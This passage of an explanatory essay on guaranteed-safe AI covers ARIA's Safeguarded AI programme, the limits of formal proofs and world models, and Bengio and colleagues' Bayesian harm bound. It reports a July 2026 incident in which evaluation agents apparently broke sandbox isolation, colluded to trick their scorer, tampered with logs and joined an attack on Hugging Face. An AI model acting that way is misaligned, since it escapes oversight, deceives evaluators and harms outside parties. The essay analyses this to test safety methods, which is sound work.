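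AI may change that. In the hope that it will, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme under Dalrymple to put guaranteed safe AI into practice. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

The programme has since changed a great deal. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), its director at the time said he had dropped a plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the needed abilities soon anyway. ARIA moved the team's £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. It also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems in favour of cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the reason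 was that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available. Ammann, the current director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become "less likely".

The programme, which Dalrymple still advises, has £59 million and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its newest part gives £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware in real use are correct. The targets range from code on millions of Android devices to systems that contain AI agents.

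This is a retreat from the broadest version of the idea, though ARIA still lists energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials among its aims. The premises are easiest to satisfy in the new focus, because in a software environment the relation between actions and outcomes can be exact, and a proof checker can confirm a proof that an untrusted AI wrote.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make their assumptions easier to establish. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proving, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them, and she plans tools to help people audit these. An AI that proves theorems quickly will prove a badly stated theorem as readily as a well-stated one. Ammann also notes that anyone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it is about the system in front of them.

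#### A false assumption in a software environment

An incident in July 2026 shows how a software environment can differ from its model. OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents in a security evaluation, each in a closed-off computing environment (a sandbox), and the design assumed that they were isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes findings by METR and the safety group Redwood Research that the agents communicated across their sandboxes without permission and worked together for days to trick the program that scored them. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models, according to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a page by the Argentine university UNDEF that quotes METR's report.

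In terms of the general template, the assumed environment E contained one agent and its sandbox, while the real one contained more than a thousand other agents and a route to outside systems. Even a flawless proof about E would not have applied to what happened.

Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of discovering some harmful trick. Among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one finds it is 70%, whether or not they can communicate. If they are isolated, about one agent on average can use the trick, but if they share a message board, one discovery lets all 1,200 use it. An evaluator who correctly measured the 0.1% rate on single agents would therefore underestimate the risk from agents that communicate.

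Two of the measures described above apply to this failure. A cautious model would have included messages between the sandboxes until somebody proved them impossible, and formal methods can address software properties like isolation. A run-time monitor could have treated the first message between sandboxes as proof that the model was false, and stopped the test. But the monitor would have needed evidence that the agents couldn't alter, and Greenblatt reports that they tried to tamper with logs.

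#### Physical and social environments

Measurements support a physical model only within the range measured. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a very ambitious option, level 4, in which a model is proved to be a simplification of the basic laws of physics. They concede that even perfect physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells that people have to observe. The computation required, which they call immense, is also an obstacle.

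Proponents give the example of an AI that designs nucleic acid sequences, with a verifier that keeps the risk of harmful uses below a conservative bound. The world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease. Sceptics answer that nobody can compute what an arbitrary new sequence would do to a human body, let alone what somebody might do with it. Proponents can reply that a safe bound doesn't need an exact prediction, because the verifier could reject every sequence that isn't close to one with a long record of harmless use. That would be much safer, but it would reject most new medicines. It also assumes that similar sequences have similar effects, when a small change can have a large effect.

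Building a usable model can also take a lot of work before anyone proves anything. One team in ARIA's programme, which wanted to make pharmaceutical supply chains safer and more efficient, interviewed more than 80 professionals to learn how the processes work before it could model them.

Social environments don't even have fixed laws for a model to approximate. A true email can mislead its reader, depending on what the reader already believes, and people change their behavior when they learn how a system treats them. Ammann suggests that in fields such as economics, verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model is useful, but a guarantee based on it depends on a description that nobody has shown to be true.

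### Bounding harm across many models

If nobody can identify the right model, an alternative is to keep many and guard against the harm that any of them predicts. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to consulting a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence, when one of them is right but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions could badly understate the danger if the correct member is in the minority, but the most pessimistic member's estimate of the danger is always at least as high as the correct member's.

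Some theories are more plausible than others, and a single absurd theory shouldn't be enough to block every action. The method gives each theory a prior weight and updates the weights as data arrives. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It estimates an action's harm as the highest probability of harm under any remaining theory, and blocks the action if this exceeds a limit.

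Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is never below the true probability of harm at any time, provided that

> α < δ · (prior weight of the true theory)

The proof uses the same tool as the certificate for the hovering drone. If the data comes from the true theory, the reciprocal of that theory's weight never rises in expectation, so the probability that it ever grows to 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the true theory's weight stays above δ times its prior, and therefore above α, so the method never discards it. The data need not be independent, which matters for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next.

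#### The price of caution

Suppose three theories started with equal weight. After some data, their weights and the harm they predict from one action are:

| Theory | Current weight | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.08 | 1% |
| C | 0.02 | 60% |

The weighted average is 1.4%. For a guarantee with δ = 5%, α must be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. Theory C has 2% of the total weight, so the method keeps it, and the bound is 60%. With α = 0.05, the method would drop C and report 1%, but the theorem would no longer give 95% confidence.

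The paper's experiment showed this conflict. An agent repeatedly chose one of ten actions with unknown rewards, and an excessive reward caused an explosion. The 1,024 theories had equal prior weight, so 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005. When α was close to 0, the method rejected nearly every action, and the agent seldom exploded but earned little. When α was close to 1, the agent often exploded. At values in between, the method did about as well as averaging over the theories. Bengio and colleagues list limiting excessive caution as an open problem, along with the amount of computation needed for the weights, the errors of the neural networks that would estimate them, and expressing a notion of harm in ordinary language.

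#### The true theory has to be on the list

In the experiment, one of the 1,024 theories was true by construction. If the truth isn't on the list, its prior weight is zero and no α satisfies the condition. More data doesn't help, because with independent observations the weight moves to the theories closest to the truth, which may all be wrong about the event that matters. In July 2026, a list of theories that all assumed isolated sandboxes would have left out the truth. Keeping many models weakens the third premise's demand, since the modeller no longer has to choose one, but somebody still has to think of the right possibility.

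Harm also has to show up in the data. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory about when harm occurs with a rival theory about when a recording system registers it. The two theories make the same predictions while the recording system works, so data from that period can't distinguish them. If α is small enough, the method keeps both theories, and it can block the first attempt to tamper with the records if the true theory counts tampering as harm. Once tampering has succeeded, the evidence favors the wrong theory.

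### Models inside capable agents

A capable agent must know a good deal about its environment. People might get a world model by extracting that knowledge instead of writing the model themselves. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that such extraction is possible in principle.

They consider an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities for moving between them. The agent receives goals that consist of up to n steps in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. It is competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues show that its choices then determine every transition probability P to within

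> √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The tester gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose pressing a button works with a probability of 0.73, which the tester doesn't know. The agent has nine attempts and may aim for exactly r successes or exactly r + 1, and its first move shows which it chose. Aiming for r + 1 is the better bet when (r + 1)/10 is below the true probability. A perfect agent prefers seven successes to six, and seven to eight, which tells the tester that the probability is between 0.7 and 0.8. More attempts narrow the range. The tester can do all this by observing the agent's behavior, without access to its internal workings.

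Richens and colleagues prove that an agent competent at goals of several steps must contain a predictive model of its environment, while an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need one. They suggest the result could help safety proposals that need such a model, because the model extracted from an agent becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments the agent can't fully observe.

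The theorem is least informative about the rare events that matter most for safety. For a transition with a probability of one in a million, an agent with n = 100 and δ = 1% could have an implied estimate that is wrong by 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, or 140 times the true value. Ignoring such an event barely lowers the agent's success rate, so the agent can be competent without learning it. The extracted model may therefore leave out an event such as the loss of the only copy of a database.

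#### Why no agent is reliable at every goal

The assumption that one δ covers all goals is also very strong. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, once goals can be arbitrarily long, it fails for any suboptimal agent that chooses its actions from the current state and the goal alone. For every δ below 1, there is some goal on which such an agent's chance of success is less than (1 − δ) times the best possible.

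The way shortfalls multiply suggests why. If an agent is 1% worse than the best possible agent at each stage of a task, then after 500 stages it has 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of the best possible chance of success. The result doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, because they fix the maximum length n. It also covers only agents without memory of earlier steps. Most language-model agents have such memory, so the result suggests a risk for them but doesn't prove it.

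Lu and colleagues therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. For a chosen transition, they test the agent only on goals whose best possible success depends on that transition and nothing else. If it passes with a failure rate δ below one half, its implied estimate of the probability P is wrong by at most

> 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

For P = 0.5, the two bounds compare as follows, in percentage points:

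| Goal length n | Failure rate δ | Richens and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 7.1 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 10% | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.4 | 3.2 |

The newer bound is much tighter when the agent rarely fails, but its δ term doesn't shrink as goals get longer, so the older bound is tighter in the last row. For rare events, the newer bound is looser until the goals become very long. If the probability is one in a million and the agent is perfect, the newer bound becomes tighter at about 125,000 steps, and its error falls to the size of the probability itself only at about 500,000.

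In one experiment, an agent planned its way through a 625-cell maze using an incomplete map it had learned from random walks. It consistently found a key and opened a door when these were placed at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were placed at transitions that had failed certification. This supports the claim that an agent needs accurate knowledge only of the few steps its task depends on, such as logging in or submitting a form.

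#### What the certificate takes for granted

The tester compares the agent's behavior with the true probability P, or a very good estimate of it, and certifies the transition if they agree. The certificate therefore shows that the agent's implied model matches a model the tester already trusts. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate doesn't extend to an unknown world without further assumptions.

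They also prove that behavior can't replace the reference. If an agent does badly on a set of goals in the real environment, one can construct a false environment in which the same behavior looks competent. An observer who infers the agent's beliefs by assuming it is competent could end up with that false environment.

The method works best where outcomes are easy to measure. Testers can submit a checkout form thousands of times on a copy of a website, measure how often it succeeds and check that the agent's choices fit that rate. They can't do the same for a supplier's reaction to a misleading email, or for a rare failure that would destroy the system under test.
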